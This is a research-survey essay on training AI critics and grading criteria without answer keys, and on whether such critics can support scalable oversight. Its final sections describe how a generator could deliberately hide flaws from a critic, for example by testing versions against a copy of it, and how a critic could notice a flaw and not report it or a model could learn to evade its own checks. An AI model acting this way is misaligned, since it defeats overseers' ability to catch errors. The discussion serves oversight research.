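1. The model writes eight answers.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads all eight and combines them into one reference answer.
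3. The frozen copy lists at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the reference, such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor.
4. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against the criteria. The reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets.

The researchers tested the method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The table gives scores (out of 1) on 500 conversations they kept out of training.

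| Model | Before training | Eight attempts combined, no training | Trained on its own criteria | Trained on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The models' own criteria worked about as well as the physicians', even though the test used physicians' criteria. But GPT-4o scored the answers in both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o scores highly. The trained model scored 0.38 when Llama wrote the criteria from the request and a reference answer, and 0.34 when Llama used the request alone.

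Agreement among answers can't expose a mistake that most of them share. Suppose someone asks how to stop a nosebleed. The right advice is to lean forward and pinch the nose, but six of the eight answers recommend leaning back. The combined answer will probably recommend leaning back too, and "advises leaning back" then becomes one of five criteria. If every answer meets the other four, the six wrong answers score 1 and the two right ones score 0.8.

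GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores, so it penalises the two right answers as heavily as if they had scored zero. Training therefore makes the wrong advice even more common in the next eight attempts.

Agreement between attempts catches scattered errors much better than errors caused by a shared false belief. If each of eight attempts has an independent 30 percent chance of making a particular mistake, most of them will make it only about 6 percent of the time. If a false belief raises each attempt's chance to 75 percent, most will make it 89 percent of the time.

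On about 1 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, combining attempts produced the right answer even though every attempt was wrong. In the example Jayalath's team describes, the attempts contained different arithmetic slips, so each correct step appeared in at least one of them. The model also stops learning from this method once its attempts converge, because the combined answer is then hardly better than a single attempt.

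### Progress during training

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model's later answers are better than its earlier ones. It uses one Qwen3-8B model both to answer requests and to write criteria. A frozen judge with only 1.7 billion parameters uses the criteria to score each answer from 0 to 1.

To train the model as a writer of criteria, the researchers pair a current answer, *a*⁺, with one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier, *a*⁻. The reward for a set of criteria *r* is

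*R* = 0.7[*J*(*q*, *r*, *a*⁺) − *J*(*q*, *r*, *a*⁻)] + 0.3*F*,

where *q* is the request, *J* is the judge's score, and *F* is 1 if the criteria follow the required format and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives the later answer 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5, well-formatted criteria earn 0.51. After 50 steps, the criteria writer stays fixed for 50 steps while the model trains to write answers that score well.

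Using a small judge favours concrete criteria, because it can't apply vague ones reliably. In one example, the task is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained model wrote five general criteria, such as whether the answer calculates the maximum area correctly. After training, it put 80 percent of the weight on whether the answer is 144. Even a weak judge can check that, but the model has in effect written its own answer key, which will be wrong whenever the model solves the problem incorrectly.

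Across twelve benchmarks, the model trained with EvoLM averaged 69.3 percent. The same model averaged 67.5 percent when trained with criteria written by an untrained Qwen3-8B, and 66.7 with criteria written by GPT-4.1. Two programming tests account for the whole advantage, since all three versions average between 67.6 and 67.9 percent on the other ten. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing, the EvoLM version scored 42.2 percent, below the 45.9 achieved with the untrained model's criteria and the 45.5 with GPT-4.1's. With OLMo-3-7B as the base model, training with EvoLM led to an average of 64.0 percent, and training with the untrained model's criteria led to 63.9.

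There is better evidence for the criteria themselves. Li, Xin and colleagues had the small judge rank pairs of answers to health questions, then compared its rankings with those based on experts' criteria. The two sets of rankings agreed 58.4 percent of the time when the judge used EvoLM's criteria, 53.0 percent when it used the untrained model's and 52.5 percent when it used GPT-4.1's. Guessing would give 50 percent, so even EvoLM's criteria are a weak guide to expert opinion.

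The assumption that later answers are better is also fragile. Suppose a set of criteria scores better answers above worse ones by a margin *m*. If the later answer is better in a share *s* of the pairs, its average margin over the earlier one is (2*s* − 1)*m*. With *s* at 60 percent, that is only 0.2*m*. Below 50 percent, it is negative, and training rewards criteria that score worse answers higher.

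Suppose that later answers are longer in 90 percent of the pairs. Criteria that favour length, with the same margin, receive a reward of 0.8*m*, four times as much as those that recognise quality. The reward is highest for criteria that track whatever has changed most consistently during training, whether or not it is an improvement. The researchers also tried pairs that don't depend on time, in which the worse answer responds to a slightly different question. Training with these gave an average of 68.6 percent, so the method apparently works almost as well without the assumption.

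### Source documents

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a document that the model being trained can't see. The method starts with three copies of one model. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task based on it. The Judge, which stays frozen, reads the article and writes criteria for a good answer. The Solver sees only the task and has to search for the information.

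Like the reference solution in SCRIT, the article lets a model judge work that it couldn't judge as well unaided. The method assumes that the article contains what a good answer needs.

To keep the tasks at a useful level of difficulty, the researchers reward the Challenger with

1 − 2|*g* − ½|,

where *g* is the Solver's average score. The reward is 1 when the Solver meets half of the criteria, 0.6 when it meets 70 percent and 0 when it meets all or none.

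Three rounds of SCOPE raised the average score on eight open-ended benchmarks from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B. Training on about 9,000 selected prompts, with criteria written by stronger models, gave averages of 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0 respectively. SCOPE's gains averaged 11.1 points on research questions but only 4.3 on creative writing and 3.0 on general assistance. This is the expected pattern if the gains come from the articles, because facts matter most in research.

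The quality of the criteria mattered more than the grading. When Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the grader from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the Solver's average changed by only 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points. The smaller model's criteria often left out facts specific to the article, so any answer on the right topic could pass.

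SCOPE also clearly shows that later answers can be worse. Graders tend to favour long answers, so the researchers penalise excessive length. Without the penalty, Qwen3-8B kept pace for two rounds and then fell to 32.8, below its score before any training. It fell to 37.4 when they stopped checking that tasks were relevant to their articles, because the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks. A method that assumes later answers are better would have trained on both declines as if they were improvements.

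### The effect on the reviser

Kim and colleagues designed TAISCORE to reward a critique based on what happens when a generator follows it. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the generator revises the draft once with each. A judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, draft, critique and revision. The judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether the targeted part improved, and whether the result still fits the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

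The researchers also used the trained critic to improve the generator. They collected revisions that the judge preferred to the original drafts and used DPO to make the generator more likely to write such answers on the first attempt. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B then wrote without a critic. The last column is the percentage of expected key points that its research reports covered.

| Critic that guided the revisions | WritingBench | Key points covered |
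|---|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | 72.33 | 71.93 |
| gpt-oss-120B, frozen | 75.41 | 73.46 |
| 8B critic rewarded for critique quality alone | 75.18 | 74.19 |
| 8B critic rewarded for better revisions alone | 75.63 | 74.37 |
| 8B critic trained with TAISCORE | 75.96 | 75.21 |
| TAISCORE, with critic and generator trained in turn | 76.72 | 76.14 |

The TAISCORE critic was slightly more useful for training a generator than a frozen critic 15 times its size, with a difference of 0.55 points on WritingBench. The difference was larger when people judged the generators' writing. On 50 writing prompts, they preferred the generator trained with the TAISCORE critic on 35 and the one trained with the frozen critic on 7.

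One reason may be that a small generator can't carry out ambitious advice. In an earlier comparison of untrained critics, an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival to a martial-arts story and giving the mentor a larger role, and the generator did both. A 32-billion-parameter critic suggested coordinated changes to the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending. The generator adopted a few of the symbols but never connected the rival to the climax.

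A critic also worked best for the generator it had trained with. Critics trained with two smaller generators raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score by 2.29 and 2.75 points, compared with 3.63 for the critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself.

TAISCORE still relies on a stronger supervisor, gpt-oss-120B, to grade every critique. The trained critic surpassed its grader at giving useful advice, much as CriticGPT surpassed the contractors who ranked its critiques. To check that the reward didn't depend on the choice of judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions. The two judges agreed on the top choice for 89.5 percent of prompts. But agreement between two capable models doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model could grade its own critiques.

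### Removing the human anchor

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model that writes grading criteria is trained without human-written criteria as a reference. It trains the criteria writer alongside a generator, using one base model with a separate small set of added weights for each role. In the full version, which keeps that reference, criteria earn rewards for distinguishing between the generator's answers, covering different qualities, resembling physicians' criteria, and helping the generator revise its answers to better meet the physicians' criteria.

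The version that Ding and colleagues call fully self-supervised drops the comparison with the physicians' criteria. It also measures improvement by the generated criteria *R* themselves, with the reward

average of *S*(*a*′, *R*) − *S*(*a*, *R*),

where *S* is the judge's score, *a* is an answer and *a*′ is the same answer revised to satisfy *R*. A pointless criterion can earn this reward easily. If *R* requires an answer to end with a proverb, few first answers will do so and nearly all revised ones will.

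The table gives results for Qwen3-4B as percentages. HealthBench Hard contains difficult conversations like those used in training, RaR-Medicine contains other medical questions, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
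| Then reinforcement learning with fixed physicians' criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Then EvoRubrics with physicians' criteria | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Then self-supervised EvoRubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

On HealthBench, the self-supervised version kept most of the gain. On the other two tests, it left the model well below its starting point, though most of that loss came from the initial fine-tuning. On a test of predicting which answer people prefer, the self-supervised criteria raised accuracy on safety questions from 28.8 to 53.8 percent but lowered it on instruction-following from 54.0 to 45.2 percent. Ding and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the emphasis on safety in the medical training data.

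"Fully self-supervised" is also an overstatement, because the model was first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V3.2 applied the criteria in both training and testing. Each result comes from a single run.

### Paying with reinforcement learning

All five methods work without an answer key but rely on reinforcement learning. Jayalath's team tried to avoid reinforcement learning by fine-tuning three models on the combined reference answers. The models scored 0.37, 0.39 and 0.28 on HealthBench, about the same as before training. With reinforcement learning, they scored 0.43, 0.43 and 0.38.

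The amount of training varies a great deal. EvoLM's main comparison trained on answers for 500 steps, with 512 answers per step, on 64 GPUs. SCOPE needed only 60 steps for each of the two models it trains. If TAISCORE's critic went through its 6,000 prompts once, it wrote 24,000 critiques, about 2 percent of CTRL's total. Training a critic without an answer key therefore doesn't require a long run, but TAISCORE needed a much larger model to grade the results.

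### Whether a closed loop must drift

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, argue that a model can't keep improving on its own output without a signal from outside. Let *X* stand for whatever makes answers good, and *Z*ₜ for the model after *t* rounds of training. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) measures how much the model's state reveals about *X*. If each round uses only text that the model generated, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

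*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ).

Processing information can preserve it or lose it, but can't create it. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to help or to harm, and a model's opinion about it is right 75 percent of the time. Settling the question takes 1 bit of information, and the opinion carries 0.19 bits. A thousand essays based on that opinion still carry no more than 0.19 bits. With an outside signal *S*, such as the result of a clinical trial, the limit becomes

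*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₜ),

where the last term is what *S* reveals beyond what the model already contains.

Li, Sun and Deng give an example of drift from their own unfinished work. Their judge had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether an answer complied. They repeatedly trained it on its own earlier judgments while keeping the answers the same. It accepted fewer answers each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although its individual critiques looked plausible. They give no figures, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a critic can drift towards rejecting everything as well as towards approving everything.

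They count frozen judges and fixed criteria as outside signals, provided that these contain relevant information the model lacks. A frozen copy of the same model doesn't qualify at the start, because it contains the same information as the model. Later it can restore only what training has erased. This can slow drift, but any new knowledge has to come from elsewhere: GPT-4o in *Compute as Teacher*, Wikipedia in SCOPE, gpt-oss-120B in TAISCORE and the DeepSeek models in EvoRubrics. EvoLM comes closest to a closed loop, with a frozen judge much smaller than the model being trained.

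Li, Xin and colleagues counter this kind of pessimism by arguing that, during its initial training, a model learns a lot about what makes answers good, and that reinforcement learning puts this knowledge to use without having to add to it. A model might recommend leaning back for a nosebleed in six answers out of eight, yet choose the correct advice when it compares the two. Training could then correct its answers without any new information about nosebleeds.

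The reply is compatible with the theorem, which limits the information in a model's weights but not how well the model uses it. The theorem also doesn't imply that a closed loop must get worse, since the information could stay the same. Any decline comes from errors in sampling and training, which may be large or small. Saunders and colleagues found that models recognise some flaws they don't put into words, which supports the idea that models have unused knowledge. *Compute as Teacher* also supports it, because learning stops once the attempts agree, as it would if the supply of unused knowledge were limited.

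How much a model can gain from unused knowledge alone is unclear, because these experiments combine that knowledge with outside help. The closest to a clean test is a small experiment by Jayalath and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 8B trained with an untrained copy of itself as the judge. It scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge. A different model graded this test, and the researchers give no comparable score from before training, so we can't tell whether the model improved.

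Researchers also disagree about how much should stay fixed during training. Li, Sun and Deng want a stable signal, while EvoLM and EvoRubrics argue that fixed criteria become less useful as a generator improves. The experiments favour some adaptation. Freezing SCOPE's Challenger after the first round reduced Qwen3-8B's final score from 43.1 to 40.5, and EvoLM averaged 68.3 percent when its criteria writer finished training before the generator began, compared with 69.3 percent when the two trained in turn. But both methods kept the judge frozen throughout, so these results show the benefit of changing the tasks or the criteria and don't test whether the judge should change too.

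## Whether such critics can help oversee more capable models

Scalable oversight needs critics that stay useful when the generator is more capable than the people checking it. The usual case for relying on them has three premises:

- Finding a flaw in an answer is easier than writing an answer without flaws.
- A developer can train a critic to find flaws without a supervisor more capable than the critic.
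- A judge who is weaker than the generator decides correctly more often after reading the critic's critiques.

If all three premises hold, each generation of critics could help people supervise the next generation of generators. If any one fails, critics may achieve little or do harm. For example, readers might not believe a critic that finds every flaw, or might be persuaded by one that is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested the premises separately, on tasks where somebody already knew the right answer, because they needed those answers to score the results.

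### Whether finding a flaw is easier

Finding a flaw is clearly easier than doing the work correctly in some cases. A program that sorts lists has to handle every possible list, but a critic can prove it broken with a single list that comes out in the wrong order, and the judge can check this by running the program. But to notice that a literature review leaves out an important study, a critic has to know the study already or repeat much of the search.

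Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI collected bugs that an earlier code reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how many tokens a newer reviewer could use for thinking. With a small fraction of the tokens that the code-generating model had used, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious bugs, and more thinking mainly reduced false alarms. But the test included only bugs that a model had already found, so it left out the hard-to-find bugs that matter most for oversight. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in code written by a model than in code written by people, and a tight token budget reduced its performance more on the model's code.

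### A weak critic that only points the way

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a modest version of the premise in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. Their weak critic only has to suggest a useful direction, such as a missing condition or an unchecked boundary case, and the strong model works out the rest. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right. For the coat problem, a critic that is bad at percentages could still help by asking what the second 10 percent is 10 percent of.

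They first left both models untrained. The strong model answered, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The table gives the percentage right on a single attempt. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | Strong model alone | After critique and revision |
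|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval | Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 |

The gain on AIME is just two problems out of 60, but the critic did no harm despite being able to solve only 40 percent of the problems itself. The gain is large on IFEval, where a weak model can often see that an answer ignores an instruction even if it could not have written a better one.

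The comparison lacks a control in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. In Kim and colleagues' writing experiments, a second attempt without advice produced about a third of the total gain, so some of the improvement here may not be due to the critic.

Jin's team varied the quality of the critiques. They gave the strong model 16 attempts at each GPQA question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. The model solved 83.8 percent alone and 90.4 percent when each attempt had its own critique. They then reused one critique for all 16 attempts. The score was 92.4 percent with a critique that had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one, 87.4 with a random critique, and 83.3 with one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Misleading critiques therefore removed the benefit. The measure also overstates the benefit of critics in general,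 because GPQA is multiple choice. A critic that only makes the strong model doubt its answers will lead it to try more of the options, including the right one. The gain of 1.5 points on a single attempt is a better guide to how much critics help.

The researchers then trained the strong model with self-distillation, the technique behind Self-Trained Verification. Here the extra information is the weak critic's advice instead of a reference solution:

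1. The strong model writes eight answers to a question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
3. A filter keeps the critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique also meets a rubric for being relevant and useful.
4. Self-distillation then trains the strong model on its original answer, with the critique shown only to the teacher.

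The student never copies the revised answers, which serve only to select critiques.

For science questions, Jin and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic. They trained on 129 questions and tested the strong model on 121 others. Its average accuracy rose from 38.2 percent to 42.7 percent after six passes over the data, then fell to 39.3 percent by the tenth. They report the peak, which they could identify only by looking at the test scores. The final gain of 1.1 percentage points equals about one test question. Phi-4 improved more on IFEval, where its accuracy rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent and was still at that level when training stopped.

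The filter limits what these results imply for oversight. It checks final answers against an answer key, so the weak critic never supervises the strong model by itself. If nobody could answer a question, the developer could not tell which critiques had led to a correct revision, and misleading critiques would stay in the training data.

### A smaller critic that learned shortcuts

Wang (2026) came to the opposite view of small critics in *TraceForge*. Wang trained a generator to reconstruct, in the style of Qwen models, the reasoning that might have led to a given answer. The critic compared a real piece of Qwen reasoning with a generated one and estimated which was real. It returned a probability without an explanation, so it was closer to Saunders and colleagues' discriminator than to critics that write critiques.

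Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred training steps, the critic had found shortcuts for telling the two kinds of text apart, and the generator could not learn from its scores. The critic still did well on pairs it had not trained on, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Wang concluded that a smaller model cannot judge a larger one and switched to a critic at least as large as the generator. The account of the failure is brief and gives no figures, so it is a useful warning but weak evidence for a general rule.

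The larger critic had a subtler problem. GPT-6.1-SOL, acting as an independent judge, gave genuine reasoning an average 66 percent chance of being genuine. Reasoning generated after five rounds of training against the critic scored 68 percent, and 82 percent when the critic picked the best of four attempts. Because generated reasoning scored higher than genuine reasoning, the judge's scores must reflect something other than genuineness. People who choose answers by how correct they look likewise risk choosing them for something other than correctness.

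Jin's critic advises a strong model that can ignore bad advice, and the answer key removes much of the rest. Nothing corrected Wang's critic, whose scores directly shaped the generator. Unlike Jin's strong model, Wang's generator was also trained to fool its critic, so it could exploit any shortcut the critic used. Shortcuts are a particular risk in Wang's task because a critic can recognise a style of writing without understanding the argument.

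A critic's size therefore seems to matter less when something else checks the outcome. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, a 4-billion-parameter critic guided an 8-billion-parameter generator. This fits the explanation, since the critic had learned from reference solutions and the generator was not training against it. Using a weak critic to guide a stronger model is probably safer than using it as that model's only source of rewards.

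### Critiques of critiques

There is reasonably good evidence that critics can improve without critiques from people or stronger models when answers are known. SCRIT, Self-Trained Verification and CTRL all did this, but each needed reference solutions, an answer key or program tests, which may not exist for problems beyond human experts.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way for people to oversee answers they can't evaluate directly. They start from the idea that checking something is easier than producing it. Judging a critique should then be easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique easier still. A person could keep moving to higher-level critiques until they reach one they can judge. Wen's team tested the idea with people criticising people, people criticising AI output and models criticising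 models, and reported encouraging evidence.

The coat problem shows both the appeal of the method and a limit. When the first critic wrongly objects that 10 percent of 200 is 10, a second critic can reply that it is 20, and the judge only has to check that one calculation. But if the first critic approves the flawed solution, the second critic has to find the error in step 2, which is the task the first critic failed. Higher levels of critique make false objections easier to dismiss, but they don't make missed errors easier to find. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier has the same limit because it checks only the problems that a critic reports.

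### Shared blind spots

A second critic is most likely to find what the first one missed if the two make different mistakes. A developer without a stronger model will often use the same model as generator and critic, or two models with similar training. SCRIT's small gain on its own solutions suggests that this is a handicap.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents doing office work in a simulated organisation, measured the handicap more directly. Models judged whether agents' runs had succeeded, including runs by agents built on the same model as the judge. Compared with other judges of the same runs, each model caught 24 to 33 percentage points fewer of its own failures than of other models' failures. Comparing judges on the same runs rules out the explanation that some models' failures are harder to spot. The test doesn't show whether a model overlooks its own kind of mistake or sees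 it and is too lenient, and these problems would need different remedies.

A different model helps only to the extent that its errors are different. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had people, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model answer the same questions, then measured how far their errors coincided. If one judge is wrong on a share *p* of the questions, another on a share *q*, and both on a share *w*, the correlation is

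φ = (*w* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges always fail together. It was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and models.

Suppose two judges are each wrong 35 percent of the time, which is close to the real error rates. If their errors were independent, the second judge would be wrong on 35 percent of the questions that the first got wrong. That figure rises to 62 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.41, and to 74 percent if the correlation is 0.60. A second model from a different company would be right on only about a quarter of the questions that the first model got wrong. People would be right on more of them, even though they were slightly less accurate overall.

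Two companies' models may share errors because they learned from much the same text, or because some questions are hard for everyone. Question difficulty probably explains part of the overlap, since people's errors also overlapped considerably with the models'.

### When help makes people worse at catching errors

The last premise concerns the judge. In the earliest experiments with critics, readers who saw a model's critiques found more of the flaws that annotators had planted in summaries. A much larger and more recent study by Shi and colleagues had a less encouraging result.

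For the paper, researchers at institutions including Sampura Research, the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid participants. The 3,957 questions resembled the work of overseeing AI. Participants judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was lying or whether a factual claim was true. The researchers chose questions that models often got wrong and took the most common answer of three participants as the human verdict.

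In one condition, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short argument for it. The order was random and the model's confidence was hidden, to keep participants from simply following its first choice. The table shows participants' results as percentages.

| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Questions that Sonnet got right by itself | 76.3 | 83.6 |
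| Questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself | 36.7 | 20.6 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people's answers became more like Sonnet's. Per 1,000 questions, they gave about 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and about 56 fewer where Sonnet was wrong, which is when an overseer's right answers are needed.

In another form of help, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the participant. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent, but on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. The division of labour had partly failed. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the smaller answers, leaving most participants only those answers to review.

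Participants also did poorly when the suggestions included the right answer. On a set of questions about lying, when they saw a correct suggestion alongside a wrong one that Sonnet secretly preferred, only 11 percent of those who picked a suggestion picked the correct one. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7 percent without help to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's.

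Shi and colleagues caution that they only compared conditions and did not establish that the help caused the difference. Each kind of help came from only one model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. On two of the eight sets, the assistants also did not have the web search that the same models used when answering alone.

The more important limitation for critics is that participants read Sonnet's arguments for answers, not critiques of them. Someone who reads plausible arguments for three different answers has no particular reason to doubt any of them, whereas a critique points to a specific claim to check. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more sensibly when it gave them search results and evidence without a verdict. This suggests that locating and explaining a flaw may help a human judge more than a verdict to accept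 or reject the answer.

A critic could still make its readers careless when it finds nothing wrong. Suppose people catch 37 percent of a model's errors by themselves. With a critic, they catch 90 percent of the errors it reports but only 21 percent of those it misses, because they have relaxed. They catch more errors with the critic than without it if it reports at least 23 percent of them. That threshold is low, but it rises if the critic mainly misses errors that people also find difficult. If people catch only 5 percent of the errors it misses, it has to report 38 percent. The drop in vigilance assumed here comes from a different kind of help, and no experiment has measured it for critiques.

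The study also tested rules for choosing between the person's judgment and the model's. A perfect rule would have reached 78.0 percent with Sonnet, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources, the best available rule averaged 0.3 points below whichever source was better by itself. Confidence was a poor guide to which judgment was right. Deciding between two conflicting judgments seems to require examining the reasons for them, which critics are supposed to make easier.

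### A reviewer that people use

OpenAI's code reviewer tests the same premise in everyday use. It writes real critiques, and its readers can check them by running the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. Programmers evidently don't accept everything it reports, but the figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from correct comments that weren't worth acting on.

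The team chose to let some bugs through because programmers ignore a reviewer that complains too often. They want each comment to have a positive expected value, calculated as

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm. If a typical bug costs an hour, a check takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment is worthwhile when it has at least a 21 percent chance of being right. For a flaw that would cost 100 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.25 percent. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs will therefore be far too quiet about rare, disastrous ones unless it treats them separately.

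In human evaluations of comments on open-source code, GPT-5 with access only to the proposed change found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Letting it consult the whole code base and run programs improved both results, and dedicated training further reduced incorrect and unimportant comments. Users can also adjust the tradeoff between finding problems and avoiding false alarms, with instructions that range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as much as possible.

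Trębacz and colleagues don't describe their reviewer's training data or rewards, so it is not possible to tell whether its training depended on human experts or a stronger model. The reviewer learned its task during the training of GPT-5-Codex and its successor, separately from the automated checks that supply rewards when the same model learns to write code. Those checks can use extra information about the task and may be oversensitive, since a false alarm during training doesn't waste a programmer's time. The team worried that a model trained to write code that passes the review would learn overcautious or stylised habits.

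The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The reviewer comments on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46 percent of those comments lead to a revision, compared with 53 percent of its comments on changes written by people. The team takes this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on its own model's code. But these figures cover only the comments the reviewer makes, so they don't include flaws that neither the generator nor the reviewer can see.

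These results also don't show how carefully programmers read code that has passed review. The team calls overreliance a serious risk because people may treat a clean review as a guarantee. The team has seen fewer follow-up bug fixes since introducing the reviewer, which is reassuring, but that count leaves out bugs nobody has found.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Geoffrey Irving, an early proponent of having AI models debate each other for a human judge, described a deeper difficulty in an interview with Tom Reed, recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. It first appeared in experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which two people debated a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. Barnes fixed several other ways for a dishonest debater to win but couldn't fix this one.

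The winning strategy was to make an argument so long and vague that neither debater could find its flaw. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that if there were a real flaw, the honest debater could point it out. Irving calls these obfuscated arguments and says there is still no good solution.

They contradict the first premise, because a false argument is easy to produce and its flaw is hard to find. Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, but all the steps look equally plausible to the critic. If the critic names a step, it has a 1 percent chance of being right. If it rejects the argument without naming a step, the judge can't distinguish it from a critic that rejects everything. The critic might have a correct verdict, and even good grounds for it, without being able to write a useful critique.

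Most experiments on critics would not reveal the problem, because they use errors that someone has already found or short solutions that an expert can check. Irving wrote in an online comment that later oversight experiments, with or without debate, have been too underpowered to detect it. Current models are also bad at the long exchanges in which the problem might appear. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, their accuracy declines after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

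### Honest mistakes and deliberate concealment

Nearly all the evidence on critics comes from unintentional errors, which occurred where the problems were hard for the generator. A generator that deliberately hid a flaw would put it where the critic was least likely to detect it.

A critic's measured accuracy on unintentional errors can be almost irrelevant to whether it catches a flaw that a generator has deliberately hidden. Suppose a critic catches 90 percent of ordinary flaws, and a generator can privately test 20 versions of a flawed program on a copy of that critic. If each version has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the generator has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. Such testing is especially easy when the critic and generator are the same model.

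A critic might also detect a flaw and not report it. Training penalises this on problems with known answers, but a model might still do it if it could tell that nobody knew the answer. A critic that shares the generator's weights would presumably share any reason the generator had to hide the flaw.

Some experiments come closer to this case. SPC rewarded a generator for fooling its critic, although only with single wrong steps in mathematics. Hall and Thompson's logs included sabotage that researchers had requested. Two of the sets used by Shi and colleagues concern deception, and on these, people were comparatively often right when the models were wrong. This is a reason to keep people involved, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy on one of these sets by 6.2 points. The assistants in that study also had nothing to gain from the deception they were helping people judge.

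A model can hide flaws without intending to, because training or repeated revision can favour whatever gets past the critic. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that their model is learning to evade its own checks, but say there is no clean way to measure this directly. They compare how often the reviewer finds problems in the model's code and in people's code, but the result would look normal if the model hid only a few important flaws.

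### Irving and Yudkowsky

Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies plan to have models supervise themselves as they improve, while also training them to have good character and monitoring them closely. He thinks this could work but sees no strong argument that it will, and said that no scalable oversight method now in use definitely works at scale. He is also wary of assuming that good behaviour carries over to new tasks. In about 2022, he worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After some training on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A critic that has learned to be rigorous on problems with answer keys could similarly fail to be rigorous on problems without them.

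Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, is more pessimistic. He debated scalable oversight with Irving at a conference in August 2026. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky says he expects aligning superintelligent AI to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

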